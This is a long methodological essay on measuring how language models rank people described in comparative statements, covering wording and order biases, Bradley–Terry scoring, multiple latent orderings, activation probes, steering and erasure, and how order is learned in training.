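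Descriptions of people can affect a model's answers, as names can. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, gave six models 300 problems that compared quantities for two people, such as the hours each spent on home repairs. Describing one person as "a woman" or "a Black person" generally strengthened the models' tendency to err in a particular direction, even though the quantities stayed the same.

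That study mainly tested wording. Each problem appeared in 14 versions, some neutral and some containing "more", "less" or "equal". Shafiei and colleagues measured directional error, which for the answer "more" is the share of problems where "more" was wrong but the model chose it. Each of the three words tended to bias answers towards itself. With neutral wording, directional error towards "more" still ranged from 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93 percent for the smallest Qwen model. Reasoning step by step reduced the bias. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may overstate the problem in current systems. Instead of searching for a perfectly neutral question, a researcher can ask the question with each word of a pair and average the results, which takes little extra work.

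Changing "Brell is faster than Tovin" to "Tovin is slower than Brell" changes both the comparative word and the order of the names. "Compared with Tovin, Brell is faster" changes only the order of the names. A researcher who tests all three forms can tell which change affected the answers. The researcher also needs to shuffle the statements, since a language model might favour whoever appears in the first or last one.

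Conflicting statements can show whether a language model overreacts to contrary evidence. If all four statements about Brell and Tovin favour Brell, the Bradley–Terry model, applied to only those two people with a standard normal prior, gives Brell an 81 percent chance of coming out ahead in another comparison. If one of the four favours Tovin instead, the chance falls to 66 percent, wherever that statement appears in the text. A language model that switches to Tovin after one contrary statement is therefore overreacting. If it switches only when the contrary statement comes last, it is giving too much weight to recent text. The researcher should make clear that the statements describe different occasions, so that the last one does not read as a correction.

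The neutral control keeps the names and the topic but removes the comparisons, as in "Brell and Tovin both learned the new software in March." The reference scores are then equal, and any consistent ranking must come from the names, their positions or the question. Another control compares the same people on an unrelated trait. If "Brell is taller than Tovin" leads the language model to rate Brell as faster at learning software, the model is extending a general impression from one trait to another.

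Texts that all follow one template may test only how the language model handles that template. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) creates training material with a prompt for sports scenarios in varied forms, including coach's notes, chat logs and referee reports. Each scenario reports a few results and leaves the reader to infer strength, effort and other causes. The same approach works for test texts if someone checks that each text contains exactly the intended comparisons.

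Five arrangements of names, two comparative words and four random orders of the statements make 40 versions of one text. Five people form ten pairs, and asking about each pair with the names in both orders, and with both "faster" and "slower", takes 40 questions for each version. The total is 1,600 questions for a single set of comparisons.

### Asking about every pair

Each question should go to the language model in a fresh conversation containing only the text and that question. Otherwise the model can match its answers to its earlier ones, which would make a ranking look more stable than it is.

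The order of names in the question can affect the answer. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, asked about pairs in both orders, recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, and averaged the two. Suppose a model chooses Brell over Tovin with probability 0.9 when the question names Brell first, and 0.6 when it names Tovin first. The simple average is 0.75. Alternatively, a researcher can add a term p to the Bradley–Terry model for the advantage of coming first:

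P(choosing i when i comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ + p)))

In this example, the gap between Brell and Tovin is 1.30 and p is 0.90. Without the effect of position, the model would choose Brell 79 percent of the time. If p were larger than the gap, the model would more often choose whichever of the two came first.

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the answers gives each person a score, which the researcher can compare with the reference score. If the language model answers with complete confidence, the fit needs a prior, as it does for an unbeaten player. In that case, only the order of the scores means much.

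Licht and colleagues compared scores using Spearman's rank correlation and the root mean squared error. The correlation measures agreement about order, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The error measures how far apart the scores are. The two sets of scores must be put on a common scale before the error is calculated, because the unit of a Bradley–Terry score depends on how consistent the judgments are. With only five people, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise identical order lowers the correlation to 0.9, and 5 of the 120 possible orders reach at least 0.9. A high correlation on one text could therefore be luck, so the result has to hold across many texts.

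An overall score can also hide the most informative answers. A language model can answer questions about directly compared pairs by finding the right sentence, so the researcher should report those pairs separately from pairs whose comparison must be inferred. The researcher should also score the Eve–Dan pair on its own, because it shows whether the model takes the strength of opponents into account.

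### Ratings from 1 to 9

Asking the language model about every pair takes many more questions as the number of people grows. Twenty people form 190 pairs, which means 380 questions if each pair appears in both orders. Asking the model to rate each person from 1 to 9 takes fewer questions.

Licht and colleagues compared these methods on three collections of political texts. People had already judged pairs of texts for fear of immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, or grandstanding in congressional hearings, and the Bradley–Terry model turned those judgments into reference scores. The language models' ratings clustered at a few values. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

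A weighted average can recover some of the lost detail. The model assigns a probability to each number before answering, and the researcher averages the numbers using those probabilities as weights. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.7, 7 a probability of 0.2 and 8 a probability of 0.1, its most likely answer is 6 but its weighted rating is 6.4. Averaging helps little when the model is almost certain of one number, as Llama-3.3-70B usually was.

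With five examples in the prompt, weighted ratings generally ordered the texts as well as or better than pairwise questions. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the rank correlation with the reference scores for advertisements was 0.92 with ratings and 0.87 with pairwise questions, and for grandstanding it was 0.66 and 0.56. Ratings were less accurate on the spacing of the grandstanding scores, with an error of 0.29 compared with 0.19 for pairwise questions. Ratings are therefore a reasonable choice for a researcher interested in the order of the texts, but less so for one interested in the distances between them.

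These results may not carry over fully to people described in a single text. A campaign advertisement contains the evidence needed to judge how negative it is, but a comparison between two people doesn't establish either person's absolute level. A rating question can therefore show what level the language model assumes. If Marek's rating is well below his rating in the neutral control, while Tom's stays the same, the model has treated "slower than Tom" as evidence that Marek is slow.

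Many commercial models do not provide enough of the probabilities to calculate a weighted average. Earlier research found that step-by-step reasoning can distort those probabilities, so Licht and colleagues avoided it. If the probabilities are incomplete or the model reasons step by step, a researcher can ask the same question repeatedly and average the answers.

### One ordering or several

A language model's answers can form cycles, just as people's statements can. Five people make ten groups of three, and random answers produce cycles in a quarter of them, or 2.5 on average. When there is one answer per pair, a researcher can count the cycles from the number of wins wᵢ for each of the n people:

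cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

Five people with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins produce no cycles. If each person has two wins, there are five cycles, which is the maximum.

A stricter test uses probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if Brell is likely to rank above Tovin and Tovin is likely to rank above Masko, Brell must rank above Masko with at least the larger of those two probabilities. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 violate it without creating a cycle. A language model that follows chains of statements and makes more mistakes on distant pairs could produce this pattern, so violations give reason to doubt that a single stored score explains the answers.

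Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied this test to seven open models. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people by who should die in an unavoidable car accident. Each task had 50 items, and every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large to come from random noise around a single ranking. They also remained when the wording and order were held fixed.

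One explanation is that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent on its own. Suppose it uses the rankings Brell–Tovin–Masko, Tovin–Masko–Brell and Masko–Brell–Tovin equally often. Brell then ranks above Tovin two-thirds of the time, Tovin above Masko two-thirds of the time, and Masko above Brell two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues described such mixtures with the formula

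P(i above j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(sᵢₖ − sⱼₖ))) ]

Here πₖ is how often the model uses ranking k, sᵢₖ is person i's score in that ranking, and αₖ is the chance that the model picks at random instead. The formula, fitted to some pairs and tested on others, predicted the model's answers as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases. It improved most on half-lives and the accident dilemmas.

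On the accident dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. For city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Averaging the rankings would hide this difference.

These estimates need some caution. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but became less accurate with five. Chawla and colleagues also note that noise shared between comparisons could be mistaken for several rankings, and that they have not yet confirmed the rankings by examining the models' reasoning or activations. All four tasks involved knowledge or values the models learned in training, not people introduced in a prompt.

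The method also requires more people than the template's five. Fitting two rankings of five people involves eleven unknowns (eight gaps between scores, one weight and two rates of random choice), but five people form only ten pairs, which supply ten probabilities. A researcher who suspects several rankings should include more people and check whether a mixture predicts answers about pairs left out of the fit.

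### Comparisons without comparative words

Test texts with explicit comparisons may be easier for a model to interpret than real writing. A post about a perfect holiday, for example, might make the reader feel worse off without containing a comparative. Zhao, Gu and Gu (2026), in *Psychologically Potent, Computationally Invisible*, collected 13,916 posts from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Sixty-seven students recorded whether the author of each post they chose seemed better off than they were, worse off, or neither.

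Language models did poorly at predicting these reactions when given a simple instruction. GPT-5 was right 52 percent of the time and the other three models 43 to 49 percent, compared with about 33 percent for guessing. Smaller models trained on the posts reached 67 to 68 percent, so the text contained usable evidence. GPT-5 mislabelled as neutral about half of the posts that had provoked a comparison, while two human readers from the same population made that mistake on about a fifth. A prompt listing typical signs of each kind of post helped GPT-5, but it still did much worse than the trained models.

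Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 nano write posts designed to provoke comparison, then showed them to 29 new readers. Each reader saw seven posts that were meant to make the author seem better off, worse off or neither. The posts shifted readers' views of their own standing in the intended direction and also affected their emotions. The sample was small, and the researchers had lightly edited the posts and given the model detailed guidance based on real ones.

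The language models failed on natural posts, although the title describes models that generate posts "they fail to detect". GPT-4.1 nano and one other of these models classified all 21 generated posts correctly, and GPT-5 missed only one. The generated posts had clearer signals, so a language model that passes a test made of tidy, artificial sentences could still miss the comparisons in an ordinary conversation.

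A test set should include some implicit versions, such as "Brell finished the software course on Monday. Tovin started the same day and is still on the second chapter." These texts have no comparative word to settle who ranks higher, so people need to label them, preferably several people per text, before the researcher computes reference scores. In Zhao and colleagues' reliability check, two additional readers agreed with the original reader's label only 63 to 68 percent of the time, so a language model that disagrees with a single reader is not necessarily wrong.

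## Probing a model's activations for a score

A model that answers every question correctly may still have looked up each answer. Its activations provide more direct evidence, because a researcher can check whether they contain a score for each person and where in the text that score appears. To do this, the researcher keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a probe to predict each person's reference score from the activations for that person.

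In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) carried out nearly the whole procedure for scores that measure how strongly a model favours a task. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks, computed a score for each task from the choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from activations. They then changed one model's activations to see whether its choices changed. The same steps work for scores that measure traits of people.

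### Where to read

The activations at a name can reflect only the text up to that name. Suppose a text first compares Eve with Ana and only later compares Ana with Ben. At the name "Eve" in the first sentence, the text has not yet shown that Ana is a strong opponent. A probe on those activations will fail, even if the model later computes an accurate score for Eve.

To avoid this, a researcher can end the text with a sentence that lists everyone in random order, such as "Dan, Ana, Chloe, Eve and Ben all start on Monday." Each name then appears once after all the comparisons. If a name has several tokens, the researcher should use the last one, because the model hasn't processed the whole name before then.

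The other place to probe is the end of the prompt, after a question about one person, such as "How quickly does Eve learn new software?" A question that names two people is less suitable because the activations may then contain only the answer. Comparing the probe's results at the two places helps to distinguish the rival accounts. A score found in the closing list was present before any question, as the stored-score account predicts, while a score that appears only after the question could come from a look-up.

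If faster people tend to come first in the test texts, a probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt could predict people's scores from position alone. In Zhou's lists of four facts, the position of the relevant fact explained 66 percent of the variation between questions in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 29 percent in Gemma-3-4B, while the identity of the person named in the question explained none of it.

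The researcher also has to choose a layer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a separate probe for every combination of layer and token position, selects one, and runs the final test only once. A model with 60 layers and two token positions gives 120 candidates, and the best one will score well partly by luck. The selection therefore needs its own set of texts, separate from those in the final test.

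### Two probes

The probe should predict reference scores instead of ranks. In the billing message, Priya's score is 0.60 above Tom's and the user's is 0.11 above Marek's, yet both pairs are one rank apart. Training the probe on ranks would treat those gaps as equal.

A regression probe predicts the score directly:

ŝᵢ = w·hᵢ + b

Here hᵢ is the vector of activations for person i, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·hᵢ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Ridge regression chooses w and b to minimise

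Σ (sᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where sᵢ is the reference score and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Suppose the activations have 2,048 entries. A text about five people has only four independent gaps between scores, so 500 texts provide 2,000 gaps, fewer than the number of weights. Without the penalty, the probe could probably match even random scores on those texts.

A pairwise probe predicts comparisons instead:

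P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(hᵢ − hⱼ)))

Since w·(hᵢ − hⱼ) equals w·hᵢ − w·hⱼ, we can call w·hᵢ the score of person i, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates a separate number for each person. Here a single set of weights must produce everyone's score from their activations, including people who were not in the training texts. *DSArena* (2026) describes a wider family of "covariate-assisted" Bradley–Terry models, in which scores depend on features of the items. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses almost the same formula to predict people's choices and gets the features from a fixed language encoder.

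The pairwise probe has no constant b, so swapping i and j turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.1, as it should. Anything that the two vectors share, such as the topic of the text, cancels out. To train the probe, a researcher computes the reference probability pᵢⱼ for each pair and chooses the weights that minimise

−Σ [ pᵢⱼ log P(i above j) + (1 − pᵢⱼ) log(1 − P(i above j)) ]

plus a penalty on large weights. This formula allows the probe to learn that one pair is nearly even and another is lopsided.

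The pairwise probe subtracts one person's score from another's, so its success cannot show that the model stores comparisons rather than scores. Kirin (2026) trained probes to tell which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. An earlier version of the paper, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, concluded that the model stores comparisons, but Kirin withdrew that conclusion. To test it properly, Kirin then compared a small neural network that scores each reply separately with one that reads both together. The first chose the preferred reply 64.9 percent of the time and the second 65.6 percent, a difference too small to show which way the model stores preferences.

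*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar-looking probe that does not assume a score for each item. The prompt contains both items and ends with either "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", and the probe uses the difference between the activations at those two endings. Since both versions contain both items, the probe could represent circular comparisons, which a probe that subtracts two people's scores can't do. If only Maiya and colleagues' probe succeeds, the model may be comparing people without scoring each one.

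### Splits

A probe can succeed by memorising details of its training texts, so the test texts should differ in three ways:

- New names, to rule out a probe that has learned that "Brell" usually has a high score.
- New templates, such as chat logs when the training texts were reports. Gilg and colleagues did something similar by leaving out one topic at a time, such as coding or fiction. The correlation between predicted and actual scores fell only from 0.87 to 0.83 for Gemma-3-27B and from 0.94 to 0.87 for Qwen-3.5-122B.
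- New comparison patterns, meaning different arrangements of who beats whom. If every text uses the five-colleague pattern, the probe can learn which place in the pattern goes with which score.

All versions of one text must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, because a reshuffled copy of a training text does not test the probe on new material. The first version of Kirin's paper reported that a linear probe chose the preferred reply 84.5 percent of the time, but the test used material from the training pairs. With separate pairs and some other corrections, the probe chose correctly 61.5 percent of the time. A small neural network's accuracy fell from 95.2 to 64.7 percent once Kirin scored each pair in both orders. The original test had always put the preferred reply first, and in about three-quarters of pairs the network favoured whichever reply came first.

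### Baselines

A probe's accuracy means little without knowing how well simpler information predicts the same scores. At least five baselines are useful:

- The share of comparisons that each person won.
- The order in which the text mentions the people and the statements about them.
- Word features, such as counts of the words and short phrases near each name.
- The activations of an untrained model with the same design and random weights.
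- Scores shuffled among the people in each text, which should leave the probe with nothing to find.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests a way to combine a probe's result with its baselines. The floor is the accuracy that simple information can achieve, and the ceiling is the accuracy that the full input allows. With accuracy measured by R², the share of variation explained, the probe's normalised score is

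U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For reference scores, the ceiling is 1 because the text determines them exactly. The floor depends on the prior. In the five-colleague example, each person's share of wins explains 50 percent of the variation in scores without a prior and 90 percent with a standard normal prior. With that prior, an R² of 0.92 would give a U of only about 0.2. Using more statements per pair weakens the prior's influence, which lowers the floor and leaves more variation for the probe to explain.

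Garg applied this method to several well-known results. One concerned a model trained on moves in Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A linear probe identified each square as black, white or empty with 74 percent accuracy. Predicting the board only from who had placed each disc, ignoring all flips, gave 80 percent. When the probe labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, it reached 99 percent, well above a floor of 81 percent. The model had tracked the flips, but the first probe missed them because it had the wrong target. Garg also found that word features did about as well as published probes of users' attributes.

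### Eve and Dan

Eve and Dan are the clearest test case. They have equal shares of wins, so win share alone gives Eve a 50 percent chance of ranking above Dan, while the reference score without a prior gives her 90 percent. If a probe trained on other comparison patterns also gives her about 90 percent, the activations must contain more than each person's own record.

With a standard normal prior, the reference probability is only 57 percent, too close to 50 for a useful test. The researcher can fix this by using more statements in the same proportions.

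A simple rule that adds an opponent's record to a person's own would still pass. It also puts Eve ahead of Dan, because Eve's opponent Ana won four of six comparisons and Dan's opponent Chloe won two of six. A longer chain can rule this out. Suppose Eve, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan and Fay are arranged in that order, and each is compared only with their neighbours. Every comparison splits evenly, except that Ben beats Chloe in three of four. Eve and Fay have equal records, and so do their opponents, Ana and Dan, so the simple rule can't separate Eve from Fay. The reference score still gives Eve a 75 percent chance of ranking above Fay, because she is on Ben's side of the one uneven link.

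Passing these tests would show that the model combines evidence across several statements, but not when it does so. A model that follows the chain after reading the question could also conclude that Eve is faster. The probe supports the stored-score account only if it finds the score in the closing list, before the question.

### Adding the direction

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, a researcher can intervene by changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change as predicted. One method, often called steering, adds a vector v to the activations for one person's name and subtracts it from another's:

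hᵢ → hᵢ + c·v, hⱼ → hⱼ − c·v

If v raises the score that the model uses, each equal increase in the dose c should add the same amount to the log-odds that the model ranks i above j. For example, if the model starts at even odds and a given dose raises the probability to 75 percent, doubling the dose should raise it to 90 percent, and tripling the dose should raise it to 96 percent.

When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B in this way, the chance that it chose the favoured task rose from about 1 percent at the most negative dose to about 99 percent at the most positive. Each dose was at most 6 percent of the average length of the activation vectors. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering worked best at layer 23, but the probe generalised best at layer 32, so the best layer for reading is not necessarily the best for intervening.

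Large doses can push activations outside their normal range. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personality traits such as narcissism and asked it yes-or-no questions. Its answers followed a logistic curve only over a limited range of doses. The researcher should therefore test small doses in both directions.

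A logistic curve is not enough to show that v represents a score. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows, for a simplified model, that steering multiplies the probability of each possible next token by an exponential factor. With two possible answers, this produces a logistic curve for any vector that favours one of them, even one that only makes the word "Brell" more likely.

Asking both who is faster and who is slower can separate these cases. If v raises the model's estimate of Brell's speed, the model should choose Brell more often for the first question and less often for the second. A vector that only promotes the name would make "Brell" a more likely answer to both. Adding v to Brell alone should also shift every speed comparison that involves Brell by about the same log-odds, while comparisons between other people stay the same. Answers about height, arithmetic and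 unrelated facts should not change.

The probe's weights may be the wrong vector to add to the activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the direction in which a model represents a property from the direction a probe uses to read it. Suppose a model represents speed along (1, 0) and likeability along (0.6, 0.8). To measure speed without picking up likeability, a probe needs weights of (1, −0.75). Adding that vector raises speed by 1.56 but also lowers likeability by 0.94. An alternative is to add the average activations for high-scoring people minus those for low-scoring people, which gives the speed direction if speed and likeability are unrelated in the training texts.

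A steering experiment that has no effect is hard to interpret. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds concepts that are present in a model's activations but have no effect when researchers steer with them, because their directions are not aligned with the model's output. The researcher should try several layers and another way of computing the vector before concluding that the model ignores the score.

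### Erasing the direction

Erasure tests whether the model needs the information. Russin and colleagues used LEACE, which changes the activations as little as possible while removing the information a linear probe could use. They found the direction that represented rank in small networks, then erased it at every layer and at every mention of an item, including in the reasoning. If they had erased it in only one layer, later layers might have rebuilt it from other tokens.

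Erasing the direction greatly reduced accuracy on an order the networks had learned in training, but barely affected answers they worked out step by step from the prompt. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Russin and colleagues then disabled the two heads that paid most attention to the relevant statements during reasoning. This reduced accuracy on orders given in the prompt but left the learned order intact. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. As controls, the researchers erased a random direction and disabled random heads.

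For people described in a prompt, a researcher can also use the closing list of names to test for stored scores. From the question onwards, the researcher blocks the model from attending to the comparisons but lets it attend to the list. A model that has stored scores could still rank the people from the activations at their names, but a model that looks up the comparisons when it answers would no longer have access to them.

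### Does a linear probe show a linear representation?

Several papers from 2026 argue that a successful linear probe is not enough to conclude that a model represents a property as a direction in its activations. Researchers often treat a probe's success as evidence of such a direction.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out that a large enough set of random features lets a linear probe recover almost any smoothly varying quantity. In a simulation, they converted two hidden numbers into 256 random wave-like features and passed these through an untrained network. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

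They propose three further tests. The first predicts the activations from the property and measures how much of their variation it explains. The second checks whether the property lines up with the directions in which the activations vary most, and the third checks whether the probe still works under new conditions. In DINOv3, an image model, a probe could read the positions of people and animals in a picture with an R² of 0.88, but those positions explained only 18 percent of the variation in the activations. In an untrained copy of the network, they explained 2 percent. When the style of the pictures changed, the correlation between predicted and actual positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one.

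Probes can also miss information that the activations contain. A model may represent many properties with overlapping directions, which can make a linear probe fail even when each property has its own direction. Other information may not be represented linearly. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares linear probes with small neural networks at predicting whether a model will succeed. They perform about equally well in most cases, but when GPT-OSS-20B reasons at length, the neural network scores 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that an accurate probe is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation.

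Kutluozen and colleagues set a strict standard, requiring a property to account for most of the variation in the activations. When a language model processes text about five coworkers, its activations also have to represent grammar, topic and what might come next. The coworkers' speed could explain 1 percent of the variation and still determine every answer about who is faster. Kutluozen and colleagues accept that their variation-based tests underrate such properties, and they have tested only image models.

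For inferred traits, a low result on the reversed probe is only weak evidence against a stored score. The untrained-model baseline addresses the problem of random features more directly, and new templates test whether the probe still works when the wording changes. Interventions matter most because they test whether the model uses a score when it ranks people. Without a successful intervention, a linear probe that beats its baselines shows only that the score can be read from the activations.

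### Changes during a conversation

A direction that works in short texts can give misleading scores later in a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. Their training data included prompts with instructions to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting which answer the model would give.

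They then had the model read existing conversations, including one in which an assistant talks about spiritual energy and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still classified general science questions correctly, but on questions about the conversation's topic it classified false answers as true and true answers as false. When the model read an argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories changed the readings much less, as did the same conversations on the smallest model tested. Steering the model in the same direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

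Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing. They tested only a few conversations, mostly unusual ones, and did not show that the probe's directions caused the answers. Gilg and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they told Gemma-3-27B to act as an evil character. The direction that had scored harmless tasks above harmful ones now scored harmful tasks higher, although a probe trained on a separate text encoder did not reverse.

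These reversals could mean that the direction no longer measures the same property, or that the model's assessment of particular statements has changed. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the stable readings for general science questions favour the second explanation. A researcher studying traits can use a similar control by introducing two new people, one clearly faster than the other, at several points in a long conversation. If the probe ranks them correctly each time while Marek's score falls, the model's estimate of Marek has probably changed. If the probe ranks the new pair in the wrong order, it is no longer reliable at that point.

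### Matching results to the three accounts

The table shows what each account predicts when the probe and interventions work as intended. Results may match different columns for different pairs. The prediction about distance is weaker for models that reason at length, because enough reasoning can make every pair easy.

| Test | Stored score | Look-up | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the reference score | Beats the baselines in the closing list, before any question | Beats them only after a question, if at all | Does no better than order of mention or word features |
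| Accuracy on uncompared pairs that are further apart | Rises | Falls | Shows no steady trend |
| Swapping names or rewording the comparisons | Ranking stays the same | Ranking stays the same | Ranking changes |
| Adding the direction to one person's name | Shifts all comparisons with that person, with opposite effects for "faster" and "slower" | Has little effect | Has little effect, or favours the same name for both words |
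| Erasing the direction at every name | Accuracy falls, especially on uncompared pairs | Accuracy stays about the same | Answers stay about the same |
| Blocking attention to the comparisons after the question begins | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls to chance | Answers change only if they depended on wording in the comparisons |

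## Scores learned in training: known people, player skill and related traits

The best evidence for the stored-score account comes from what models learn during training. Training texts rarely give scores for people and mostly compare individuals who are close to each other, such as two players in the same league. A network can still build a single scale from these local comparisons.

### From neighbouring pairs to a line

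*The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* describes perhaps the simplest way to learn scores from comparisons. Every item has a fixed vector, and one list of weights turns each vector into a score. When the learner is told that one item ranks above another, it checks whether the higher item's score leads by a set margin. If not, it adds a small multiple of the difference between the two vectors to the weights, which pushes the scores apart.

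Suppose the vectors for Priya, Tom and Marek have length 1 and are at right angles. All scores start at zero, the margin is 1, and each correction moves a score by 0.1. Training on "Priya is faster than Tom" raises Priya's score to 0.1 and lowers Tom's to −0.1. Training on "Tom is faster than Marek" then brings Tom's score back to 0 and lowers Marek's to −0.1. After about ten rounds, Priya's score is near 1, Tom's is near 0 and Marek's is near −1. The gap between Priya and Marek is twice as wide as each of the other two gaps, although no training statement compared them.

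This works because each item has its own number. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization* (Lippl et al., 2024) found that models that add up separate contributions from each item encode transitive relations automatically. A learner that stored a separate answer for every pair could memorise both statements and still have no answer for Priya and Marek.

The even gaps described earlier come from a short proof by Singh. Each of N items has a vector hᵢ and a score sᵢ = w·hᵢ, where w is a fixed direction of length 1. Training requires each item's score to exceed the score of the item below it by at least γ. It also includes weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step and so favours short vectors. The problem is therefore to minimise

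Σ ‖hᵢ‖², subject to sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Any part of a vector at right angles to w adds length without changing the score. The shortest solution has no such parts, so all the vectors lie along w. The problem is then to minimise the sum of the squared scores. If a gap is wider than γ, moving the items above it down and the items below it up reduces that sum, so every gap must equal γ. The sum is smallest when the scores centre on zero, which gives

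sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2), for i from 0 to N − 1

With four people and a γ of 1, the scores are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares add up to 5.

### Why the ends stretch

In the networks Singh trained, the middle items bunched together and the end items lay further out than equal spacing would predict. Singh attributes this to each end item appearing in only one comparison.

That explanation contradicts the proof, in which each end item appears in only one comparison and the gaps are still equal. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from zero, so moving an end item outwards increases it more than moving a middle item outwards by the same amount. In the four-person example, widening both end gaps to 2 raises the sum of squares from 5 to 13.

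The stretch does appear if training rewards wider gaps without requiring a fixed margin. Singh's networks learned with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the right answer. If only the scores can change, combining this loss with a penalty on their squares gives the same calculation as a Bradley–Terry model with a normal prior. Suppose five people stand in a row, the text contains one statement about each neighbouring pair, and the prior is standard normal. The most probable scores are then +0.41, +0.07, 0, −0.07 and −0.41, so the end gaps are five times as wide as the middle ones. This is because raising the second person's score widens the gap below but narrows the gap above, while the first person has no gap above to narrow. The number of comparisons therefore matters only when training allows a smaller gap in return for shorter vectors.

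Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, derived a similar stretch for a simplified network that learns with squared error and can partly memorise individual pairs. If j counts down from the top of a row of n items, the scores are proportional to

sinh( ((n + 1)/2 − j) λ ), where cosh λ = (1 + 1/c) / (1 − α)

Here α measures how much the network represents a pair as its own unit, and c is large when the penalty on weights is weak. The gaps become equal only as α and the penalty both approach zero. With almost no penalty and an α of 0.15, a typical value for one common kind of simple network, the outermost gaps in a row of nine are 3.8 times as wide as the innermost ones.

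Neither calculation covers a full language model, and nobody has shown which cause applies to Singh's networks. Reference scores computed with a prior are also spaced farther apart at the ends, which is another reason not to train a probe on ranks.

### Small networks, Qwen and sports teams

Singh's main experiment used one-layer transformers with about 50,000 parameters. The transformer is the design behind most current language models. Each network learned a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items from neighbouring pairs only, and Singh tested it on all the other pairs. An order of 15 items gave 14 training pairs and 91 test pairs.

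The networks learned the training pairs almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the items' vectors moved onto a line. This line never formed without weight decay. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's true rank and its position along the vectors' direction of greatest variation was 0.96. The networks were also more confident about pairs of items that were further apart, even when accuracy had reached its maximum.

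Both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs got worse with further training. Singh reports measurements from the point in training when accuracy on those pairs was highest. This inflates the results, because Singh used the test pairs to choose the stopping point. The evidence is also correlational, since Singh did not move any vectors along the line to see whether the answers changed.

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* had already found a similar arrangement in small networks that learned an order of seven images in their weights. In the networks' activations, pairs of images lay along a line according to which image ranked higher and by how many steps. Networks that received the order only in the prompt, and were trained only on questions about neighbours, did not show this arrangement.

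Singh also looked for such lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model from Alibaba. The model read the digits from 0 to 9, the twelve months, and size words from "tiny" to "gigantic", one at a time. Position along one of the main directions of variation correlated with order at about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months. Singh attributes the weaker correlation for months to their circular order, in which January follows December.

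The directions that probes found for digits, months and sizes were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosines below 0.2. This is only weak evidence that the model has no general direction for "more". Each probe was trained on only about ten words, each represented by more than a thousand numbers, so many directions would have fitted equally well. Two probes could therefore produce unrelated directions even if the model had a shared one. This test was correlational too, and it did not involve people.

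Cheng and Lippl ran experiments that come closer to comparisons between people. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on questions about which of two sports teams would win. The nine teams formed a single order, and the training questions covered only teams next to each other in that order. The models generalised to the other pairs, and were usually more accurate when the two teams were further apart in the order.

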